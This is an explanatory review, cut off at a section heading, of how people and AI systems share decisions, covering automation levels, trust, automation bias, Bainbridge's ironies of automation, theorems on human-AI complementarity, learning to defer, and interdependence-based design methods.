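# Designing AI systems and human operators to decide together: shared decisions, mutual trust, complacency and handover

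## What it means for a person and an AI system to share a decision

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system both contribute to a choice, and the person is usually accountable for the result. Pilots, drivers, radiologists and software engineers all make some decisions this way. The research grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of its vocabulary comes from work on autopilots and industrial plants that predates today's AI systems.

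Suppose a radiologist is checking a brain scan for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. An AI system has already checked the scan and marked a spot on one artery. The radiologist is the operator, the person who works with the system and answers for the outcome. The mark is the AI's recommendation, and the radiologist's report on whether there is an aneurysm is the final decision. Often the mark will draw attention to something a tired radiologist would have missed. But the system also marks harmless things, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small vessel branches off.

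*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured the effect of such false marks. Nine readers each read 20 cases twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the mark. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. With only 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the false marks misled inexperienced readers the most.

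Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts cognitive AI systems, which interpret a situation and then recommend or take a decision, with older automation such as lifts and washing machines. The older machines follow rules fixed in advance, which an operator can learn. A cognitive AI system can respond to a new case in a way that neither its operator nor its designer foresaw.

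### Three ways of sharing

In the aneurysm case the AI advises and the person decides. Nothing happens until the radiologist signs the report.

Under supervisory control the AI acts and the person watches. An airline pilot works this way with the autopilot on, and so does an engineer who gives a software agent a task and stops it if it goes wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military uses in mind, describes the supervisor's job as choosing the goals, monitoring whether things are going normally, and diagnosing the problem and stepping in when they are not.

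The person and the AI can also divide the task. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes triage, in which the AI sorts examinations by how likely they are to contain cancer before a radiologist sees them. It also describes clinics where the AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read every examination. Dividing the task can change the human's part of it. If the AI gives the radiologist a set of examinations with a higher proportion of cancers than the set they trained on, their threshold for flagging an image may drift without anyone noticing.

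Researchers disagree about whether to call the AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users about what the machine can do, and prefers terms like "supertools" that leave the person plainly in control. The National Academies committee kept the word, arguing that it draws designers' attention to coordination and mutual back-up, and that teammates need not be equals (the military has long worked with dogs). Both sides still want the human in charge, the committee partly because people perform better when they stay engaged in the work.

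### Levels of automation

How much should the machine do? Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and proposed a scale with ten steps. In the form that later researchers mostly use, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
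4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer suggests one and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

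The aneurysm system is at level 4. The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is distracted for a minute, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single level of automation doesn't show which parts of the work the machine does, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. The aneurysm system does much of the analysis but carries out no actions. The choice of levels matters, they argue, because automation changes the operator's work rather than simply reducing it. The National Academies committee adds that people have misread such scales as meaning that any control the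 machine gains is control the human loses.

Driving has its own scale, from 0 to 5, maintained by the engineering body SAE International. Its numbers do not correspond to the ten steps above. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it by watching the road the whole time and is still responsible for the driving. At level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. The driver may look away, for example to read email, but must take control when the car requests it. That transfer is a handover, and the takeover time runs from the request until the driver has control.

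### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or a person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice, leaving the system switched on or not checking it.

Trust and reliance usually go together, since people tend to use what they trust. But reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it. A radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may doubt the AI and still pass every unmarked scan after a glance. A questionnaire about trust would not show how heavily this radiologist relies on the AI.

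Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Raising trust is a poor design goal on its own, because more trust would have helped the mills but made things worse on the ship.

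Trust also needs to match a system's performance on each kind of case, not just its average performance. Suppose the aneurysm system is excellent on large bulges and poor on small ones. A radiologist who trusts it moderately on both will second-guess it on the large ones and accept its mistakes on the small ones. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether that trust applies to a particular function of the system or to the system as a whole.

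### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its failures warrant. Automation bias means following a wrong recommendation, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers long treated them separately, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combined them in one account based on attention. The two overlap, as when a radiologist skips the slices the system left unmarked and so misses an aneurysm.

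Complacency and automation bias can also occur separately. A radiologist who skips the unmarked slices when the AI happens to be right has been complacent, even though no error results. Another radiologist may study a marked vessel for two minutes, talk herself into seeing an aneurysm and report it. She was not complacent, because she checked, but the recommendation still biased her judgement. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Experiments have found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so a lighter workload may reduce it, but that would have done little for the second radiologist, who had already looked hard.

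Experience is not a dependable defence either. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists were. They rated 82.3% of images correctly when the supposed AI suggested the right category, but only 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one.

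### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a human-AI pair does well depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation means that the pair scores higher than the human alone. Synergy means that it scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. If a radiologist gets 80 cases in 100 right, the AI 90 and the two together 86, there is augmentation without synergy. The radiologist has gained from the AI, but the patients would have done better with the AI alone.

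That pattern is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to pool 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each result as the difference in average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above humans alone, conventionally a medium-sized effect, but 0.35 below the better of the two members working alone. Only 171 comparisons support the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and those that did may be unusual. Results also varied so much between studies that the averages predict little about any one workplace. The pool includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI systems in it lag behind those now in use.

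Augmentation was larger where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. This is unsurprising, since a strong adviser can greatly improve a weaker partner's performance even if the pair still does worse than the adviser alone. Synergy also requires someone to be able to tell whose answer to use in each case, and theorists have worked out formal conditions for it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more augmentation and more synergy where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. They suggest testing this in future experiments, since the studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways too.

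### Bainbridge's argument

A pair under supervisory control faces another difficulty, which grows as the machine improves. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation* for industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

In this argument, a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

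Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. But manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a novice. Worse, operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

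Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Researchers call this operator "out of the loop", meaning that they are no longer following the situation closely enough to act in it.

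Bainbridge thought operators could not simply watch more carefully. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to make those decisions faster and better than they can. They can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

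As automation improves, operators intervene less often and have less practice when they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Her suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so for such faults she recommended teaching general strategies.

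This argument rests on small studies and knowledge of industrial plants, and it does not measure the size of the losses. Some of the work Bainbridge cites also points to gains. In one pair of findings, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot, which relieved them of other work. How far the argument extends to AI advice depends on what the operator still does. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the AI's marks keeps practising. One who sees only the cases that an AI could not settle gets plenty of hard cases but misses the ordinary ones, from which radiologists learn what normal looks like.

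### Kinds of evidence

No single method can settle all of these questions. Mathematical theory can establish what conditions a person and an AI system must meet to decide better together than either does alone, but researchers still have to check whether real pairs meet them. Design studies follow engineers and operators as they work out who should do what, often before anyone has measured the results. Controlled experiments are the best tool for establishing cause and effect, since researchers can deliberately include a wrong recommendation and count how many participants follow it. But these experiments are artificial, because participants know they are in a study and their mistakes harm nobody.

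Surveys reach many operators and measure trust better than reliance. Simulators and test tracks let researchers stage emergencies too dangerous for a public road. Researchers need field trials and observations in working clinics to learn whether skills fade over months. Records of use cover far more hours than any trial, but they contain only what the software logged, and without a comparison group they rarely show why people behaved as they did. Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure in great detail, including what was on the display and where the operator was looking, but their files do not cover the days when the same crew and machine got it right.

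## Theory: when a pair can outperform both of its members

When a radiologist and an AI system agree about a scan, the pair will usually give their shared answer, whether or not it is correct. So if the pair is to outperform both of its members, nearly all of the gain has to come from cases where they disagree. Theorists, many of whom call synergy "complementarity", have worked out how often the pair must pick the right answer in those cases, and why that is hard.

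### Counting who was right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe each yes/no decision with three digits, which stand for the human's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order. Each digit is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. In pattern 101, a radiologist overruled a mistaken AI, and in 010 the radiologist overruled a correct one. In 011, the radiologist corrected a mistake by following the AI's advice, and in 100 the radiologist gave up a right answer by following it.

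Write Pr(101) for the share of all cases that show pattern 101. Two conditions then describe how well the pair settles its disagreements:

- Human Correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic Correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

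Their Theorem 1 also assumes Agreement, which means that if the human and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Under Agreement, a pair achieves synergy exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold.

The proof is short. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting cancels the patterns they share:

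Pr(final right) − Pr(AI right) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

The same subtraction for the human gives:

Pr(final right) − Pr(human right) = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

In patterns 110 and 001, the final decision contradicts the answer the human and the AI shared. The Agreement condition rules out both patterns, so the last bracket is zero. The pair then beats the AI if Human Correction holds, and beats the human if Algorithmic Correction holds.

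If we don't assume Agreement, the last bracket stays in the equation. In this general case, Theorem 4 shows that synergy requires both Pr(101) − Pr(010) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) to be larger than Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net loss in accuracy from overturning shared answers.

This is closer to a restatement of the result than a prediction of it. Under Agreement, Human Correction just means that the pair did better than the AI. It is still useful for diagnosis, because it shows which kind of disagreement made a pair lose its advantage.

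### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. Two of the datasets show how the conditions work:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
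| Final decision | 77% right | 80% right |
| 101 (human rightly overruled the AI) | 202 | 954 |
| 010 (human wrongly overruled the AI) | 238 | 251 |
| 011 (AI corrected the human) | 46 | 827 |
| 100 (AI misled the human) | 21 | 540 |

For knee MRI, Human Correction fails because 202 is less than 238, but Algorithmic Correction holds because 46 is more than 21. The radiologists did slightly better with the AI than alone, but still worse than the AI alone. In colorectal endoscopy, both conditions hold by a wide margin, and the pair outperformed both the endoscopists and the AI. The endoscopists sometimes rejected an answer that they and the AI had both given, but this helped more often than it hurt (245 cases against 173).

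Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets: colorectal endoscopy, an endoscopic study of ulcerative colitis, and spinal X-rays. The X-ray readers broke Agreement too, overturning 16 right answers they shared with the AI and 10 shared wrong ones. That net loss of 6 right answers was small beside net corrections of 36 and 33, so the final decisions were still right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the clinicians and 78% for the AI.

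In all four datasets without synergy, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that people who work with a strong AI come to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors, so the pair loses the benefit of human judgement.

Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, because they show that the clinicians relied on the AI too little. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 knee readings, and the final decision followed the radiologist in 440 of them. When the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, the radiologist switched in only 46 of 284 cases. In the other three datasets without synergy, clinicians also kept their own answer in roughly 70% of disagreements. In all four datasets, they rejected right advice more than five times as often as they accepted wrong advice.

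A simpler explanation is that a better AI is harder to beat. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven datasets, and the clinicians improved with advice in every one. Any improvement produced synergy where they started ahead of the AI, but where they started behind, they improved by less than the AI's lead. Either the radiologist or the AI was right on about 95% of the knee readings, but the pair was right on only 77%, which shows how rarely the radiologists could tell when the AI had the better answer.

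### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that letting the more confident member decide is not a safe remedy, and neither is any similar rule, even when both members are perfectly calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 60% of the scans to which a member gives a 60% chance of an aneurysm do have one. The proof applies to fixed rules that turn the two members' probabilities into a yes or a no.

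Their theorem requires only that the rule never do worse than the less accurate member. The only rules that always meet this requirement follow the same member every time, except when the other member is completely certain. Any other way of combining the two will, in some settings, do worse than both.

A small example, built along the lines of their proof, shows how this happens. Suppose there are 24 scans:

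| Number of scans | One member's estimate | The other's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 30% | Aneurysm |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | No aneurysm |
| 14 | 30% | 0% | No aneurysm |

In each row, the human gives the higher estimate on half of the scans and the AI on the other half. Both are calibrated. For example, three of the five scans that the human estimates at 60% have an aneurysm. Working alone, each member gets 19 scans right by reporting an aneurysm whenever the estimate is above 50%.

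If the more confident member decides, the pair clears all six scans with an aneurysm, because an estimate of 30% is further from 50% than an estimate of 60% is. The pair gets 18 right, fewer than either member alone. Averaging does no better, because the average of 60% and 30% is 45%, which is still below 50%.

But someone who had seen this pair's past results would know that 60% from one and 30% from the other always means an aneurysm, and would get all 24 right. The pair lacks this knowledge of how its two sets of estimates relate to each other. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to supply it. The first is independence. Majority votes and similar methods work if the members' errors are unrelated, but nobody can guarantee that a radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan will err independently. The second is to learn from records of what both members estimated and what turned out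 to be true.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy across every possible setting, but synergy is still possible in a particular clinic. The theorem applies to yes/no answers scored as right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the two members' probabilities is never worse than using the less accurate member's alone. A radiologist can also look at the scan again instead of relying only on the two numbers that a rule combines.

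### Shared evidence and double-counting

Looking again helps only if the radiologist knows how much the AI's opinion adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI's accuracy from its marginal value, which is how much the AI's advice could improve the decisions of someone who already has the human's information and uses the advice perfectly.

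An accurate AI that reads the same image in the same way as the radiologist has almost no marginal value. An AI can add much more when it works from different evidence and its errors are independent of the doctor's. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same person and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%.

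For squared error and a family of similar measures, the benefit of advice is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the advice makes the person perform worse.

Amin and colleagues focus on one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which people treat advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a bulge is an aneurysm. She then notices an irregular outline that is four times as likely with an aneurysm as without one, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI marks the bulge because of the same outline. If she treats the mark as new evidence of equal strength, she multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. A surgeon who operates above 90% would now operate, even though the mark added no new information.

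How much this matters depends on the information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. In the model, the human and the AI each see part of a large pool of small clues and form an estimate. Seeing more clues makes an estimate more precise, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes in one of three ways, depending on the overlap. Suppose the radiologist's evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of 45%, the radiologist with advice does best until the AI is about 1.55 times as precise as she is, after which the AI alone does best. With an overlap of 67%, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, so she should ignore any system less than 0.68 times as precise as she is, and the pair is best only when that ratio is between 0.68 and 1.10. With an overlap above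 75%, the pair is never best, and whichever of the two is more precise should decide alone.

So a hospital could buy an informative system and get worse diagnoses. This could not happen if doctors combined the evidence perfectly, because they could always give redundant advice no weight.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

To use advice perfectly, a person must also know how reliable the adviser is, and people often don't know this when the AI model or the kind of task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person in this position can still be sure of gaining from the AI. They compared the pair with the human alone, so their result concerns augmentation rather than synergy.

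A pair is guaranteed a gain if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the human's. To achieve this gain, the pair starts with the human's forecast and adjusts it slightly upward if the AI's forecast is higher than the human's would lead one to expect, or slightly downward if it is lower. If the human and the AI share errors, this adjustment may move the forecast away from the truth.

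When the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is still possible only if γ < δ × e. Here γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and e is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is error. A more accurate human has a smaller e, which makes the condition harder to meet, so the experts hospitals most want to keep involved are the least assured of benefiting.

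Byun and Wilder then looked at real forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that surprises everyone counts as an error for both. For forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They also tried prompting the model to correct human errors or argue against the obvious view. Only a contrarian prompt on the social science forecasts made the correlation negative, at −0.34. Combining those forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error by about 6%.

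### Does automation win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, automation is ultimately unavoidable, in the sense that the AI alone will outperform the person it advises. This conclusion holds in their model but depends on several assumptions.

The AI alone can beat the pair only if people keep misusing its advice. If the radiologist learned to discount the part of the advice that repeats what she had already seen, the AI alone would never beat the pair, however good it became. The overlap between her information and the AI's must also be greater than zero, because otherwise she has nothing to count twice.

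Improving the AI may not be enough for it to reach the threshold. Suppose the radiologist already has half of the AI's evidence. In the same version of the model as before, the AI must be 1.41 times as precise as she is to outperform the pair on its own. Suppose also that 60% of her evidence comes from examining and talking to patients, and that the AI gets none of this evidence. Then the AI can never be more than 0.8 times as precise as she is, even if it extracts everything from the data available to it. The pair therefore stays ahead permanently, even though it double-counts the shared evidence. A hospital could change this by giving the AI recordings of the consultations, but that would give it new information rather than make it better at using the data it has.

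A less obvious assumption is that there are only three arrangements: the human decides alone, the AI decides alone, or the human sees the AI's advice on every case. A human who does worse with the AI's advice than the AI does alone might still do well with it if the two split the cases between them. The model cannot capture this because it assumes the AI is equally precise on every case, which is rarely true of real systems.

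The conclusion is therefore most convincing for tasks where both members see only the same image. It is much weaker when the operator has information the AI can't get, or when someone can work out in advance which cases the AI handles badly.

### Letting the AI choose who decides

In learning to defer, an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Earlier systems passed on a case whenever their prediction was too uncertain. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how good the person is. If an AI is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the AI should decide those cases itself, even when its prediction is uncertain.

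Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad, the optimal rule is for the AI to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. An AI that is 70% sure should defer to an expert who is right on 75% of such cases, but an AI that is only 55% sure should decide for itself if the expert is right on half of them.

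To train such a system, they add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct diagnosis on every case, and also rewards "defer" on cases the expert got right. They prove that the ideal solution to this training problem follows the optimal rule.

Training the AI together with the deferral rule matters when the AI has limited capacity. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. If engineers train the AI on all the cases, the line fits neither group well. If they train it together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The AI then performs worse alone than if it had been trained on all the cases, but the system as a whole performs better.

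This approach avoids double-counting, because the person doesn't see the AI's answer. It also supplies the records that Peng and colleagues found missing. But it treats the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box", as Madras and colleagues put it. The system learns how accurate the person was on past cases and assumes they will be equally accurate on future ones.

A person's accuracy can change over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which the share of cancer-free examinations they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system trained on their average accuracy would pass them too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning. The paper's method tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and adjusts. It outperformed standard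 methods on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. It also learns about the expert only from the cases it passes on, and in a hospital the true diagnosis may take months to arrive.

Deferral can itself change how people decide. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people who tire in proportion to the number of cases the AI sends them, so each deferral makes the next one less reliable. A model of fatigue leaves out other reactions, such as a radiologist's decision threshold drifting when the AI has already sorted the cases.

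### What theory cannot show

A theorem can't show how often real pairs meet its conditions. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work, so a hospital can't yet look up whether its radiologists are in the range where advice helps. Human and Algorithmic Correction are easier to measure, but only on past cases with a known diagnosis, and updating the AI can change the results.

Accuracy may also be the wrong target. In the reliance patterns, a missed aneurysm and a false alarm count as equal errors. A pair could therefore satisfy every condition for synergy by clearing more healthy scans while missing more aneurysms, which few patients would consider an improvement.

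The simplest models also leave out some of what can happen when a pair deliberates. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two possible diagnoses, a pair may settle on one that neither member proposed at first. Deferral rules this out because the final answer always comes from one member. Most of the formal work also covers one person and one AI, according to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), whereas a hospital may have two readers, an AI, and a senior colleague who settles disputes.

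Above all, these models treat the operator's habits as fixed. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) lists training, task structure and a shared understanding of the work among the factors that determine how well a team performs. Designers can change all of these, but the theorems don't show which changes would help a radiologist learn to recognise the 238 knee readings on which the AI was right.

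## Design studies: dividing the work and building systems with operators

Designers have to divide a job between people and machines before anyone can measure how well the two perform together. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what each did better in a report on air traffic control. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could split a job into functions and use the list to assign each one to people or machines.

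The approach later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. Some entries are outdated. Recognising patterns, for example, is now the main job of the AI system that marks aneurysms.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that updating the list can't fix it, because such lists assume that a machine can take over a piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Suppose an air traffic controller gets software that draws new routes around storms. She now has new tasks, such as checking routes she didn't draw, learning which storms the software handles badly, and explaining its choices to pilots. She may also lose the mental picture of the traffic that she used to build by drawing the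 routes herself. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together, instead of how to divide tasks between them.

Defenders of the list reply that it is a simple approximation that gets the most important pattern right, and that the 1951 report already described some of the problems Bainbridge later made famous. Someone also still has to decide what the software will do. People who allocate functions today have changed their method in response to the criticism. A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, summarised in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), treats allocation as a way to explore the trade-offs between several possible divisions. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, still give speed and precision to the AI and ethical judgement to the human, but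 add that the human's functions must combine into a role that makes sense to the person doing it. The objection is therefore decisive against a list that fixes the division permanently, but weaker against a first draft that designers expect to revise after watching people use the system.

### Designing the pair as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering in the 1980s, proposed studying the operator and the machine as a single "joint cognitive system", judged by whether the two together keep control as conditions change. In air traffic control, a designer would ask whether the controller and the software can keep aircraft safely apart when the forecast is wrong, rather than which of them forecasts better.

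Mussi and colleagues explain how this changes the order of design. Designers begin with the limits that physics and regulations put on safe action, whether a person or a machine is acting. For air traffic in a storm, these limits would include fuel, the minimum distance between aircraft and any closed military airspace. Designers add the strengths and weaknesses of the people and machines later. One method, Ecological Interface Design, displays the limits so that a controller can see why a route is impossible and which options remain. Another, the Joint Control Framework, places everyone's activities on a timeline so that designers can work out when each piece of information should appear.

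*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns the same idea into a procedure for engineers designing robots that work with people. It distinguishes hard interdependence, where one party can't do the job without the other, from soft interdependence, where help is optional but improves the result. Solving one dependency can also create another. For example, a blind person depends on a guide dog for navigation, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

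A designer has to support these relationships in both directions. Johnson and colleagues group the requirements into observability (each party can see what matters about the other's state), predictability (each can anticipate what the other will do) and directability (each can influence what the other does).

### An interdependence table, step by step

In this example, a storm is moving across a controller's sector, so she and an AI system have to reroute a dozen aircraft. The ratings below are invented to show the method.

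The designers first break the job into subtasks small enough that everyone agrees on what each involves: predicting the storm's path, drawing up routes, choosing one for each flight and instructing the pilots. They also list the knowledge, skills and resources each subtask requires.

Next they rate one party as the main performer of each subtask and the other as its supporter, then swap the roles and rate again. The performer may be able to do the whole subtask reliably, do all of it with some errors, contribute but need help, or do none of it. The supporter's help may be essential, make the result more reliable, make the work faster, or be impossible. The AI, for example, can draw up whole routes but makes some errors because it doesn't receive pilots' radio reports of turbulence. The controller hears those reports, so there is a soft interdependence in which her support would make the routes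 more reliable.

From the ratings the designers work out what the two must be able to observe, predict and direct:

- The AI needs the turbulence reports, so the controller needs a quick way to enter them. She also needs to see how old the AI's forecast is.
- She needs to know which flights the AI is about to move and when it will next revise the routes. The AI needs to know which flights she plans to handle herself.
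- She needs to be able to close off an area or lock a route so that the AI leaves it alone. The AI needs a way to draw her attention to a route that will soon be unsafe.

With Fitts's list, designers would only have assigned route drawing to the AI. The table adds a forecast time, a lock button and a field for turbulence reports, all of which engineers can build and test. But the table depends on its ratings being right, and people may not yet know how often a new AI system makes errors.

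### Adding willingness and permission

Someone who can do a task won't necessarily do it. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) extends the table into Interdependence and Trust Analysis (ITA). For each subtask, designers consider the human alone, the machine alone, and both together. Each option must be able to do the subtask, be willing to do it, and be allowed to by outside factors such as rules and resources.

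A single failed check rules a performer out. If one party passes alone and the two also pass together, then that party can do the task with optional support. For the storm, the table might look like this:

| Subtask | Controller alone | AI alone | Both together | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the storm's path | Unable | Passes | Passes | AI alone, AI with optional support, or both jointly |
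| Draw up routes | Unwilling | Passes | Passes | AI alone, AI with optional support, or both jointly |
| Choose a route for each flight | Passes | Not permitted | Passes | Controller alone, controller with optional support, or both jointly |
| Instruct the pilots | Passes | Not permitted | Not permitted | Controller alone |

This controller could draw a dozen routes by hand, but she doesn't want to do it alone while keeping the rest of the traffic apart. A table listing only abilities would not show her reluctance. It would also include the AI choosing the routes as an option, because only a rule prevents that. If the rule changed, the designers could see at once which new arrangements it allowed.

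The willingness check is harder to apply to the machine. Centeio Jorge treats every team member as an agent with intentions, but calling most current software "unwilling" would add little to calling it "unable" or "not permitted".

In the first of the evaluation's two phases, two pairs of researchers in human-machine interaction filled in an early version for a human and a robot frying vegetables. The researchers found its 24 cells per subtask overwhelming. Centeio Jorge and colleagues cut the number to nine, partly by assuming that whenever joint work is possible, support is possible too. That assumption can fail, since a controller might be willing to plan routes jointly but refuse to be on call as a back-up.

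In the second phase, two firefighters and three researchers met online for an hour and a half. They had 20 minutes to complete the table for a robot searching a burning building that firefighters could not enter. They agreed on a result, and four of the five said the method would help with planning. But they had a lot of trouble with definitions, which accounted for 44 of the 50 codes the analysts assigned to remarks during the exercise. One participant thought driving the robot by remote control was joint work, and another thought it was human support.

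Participants also wanted to know how to choose between the remaining arrangements. ITA leaves this choice to the designers because figures such as each arrangement's workload are hard to obtain. One participant would not use the table in a rapidly changing situation. That objection would apply to using it during a storm, but not to using it to plan for one. The exercise shows that a small group can use the table to organise a discussion. Nobody built the robot team described in the exercise, so there is no evidence yet that a team with the resulting design would find more people in the fire.

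### Operators in the design process

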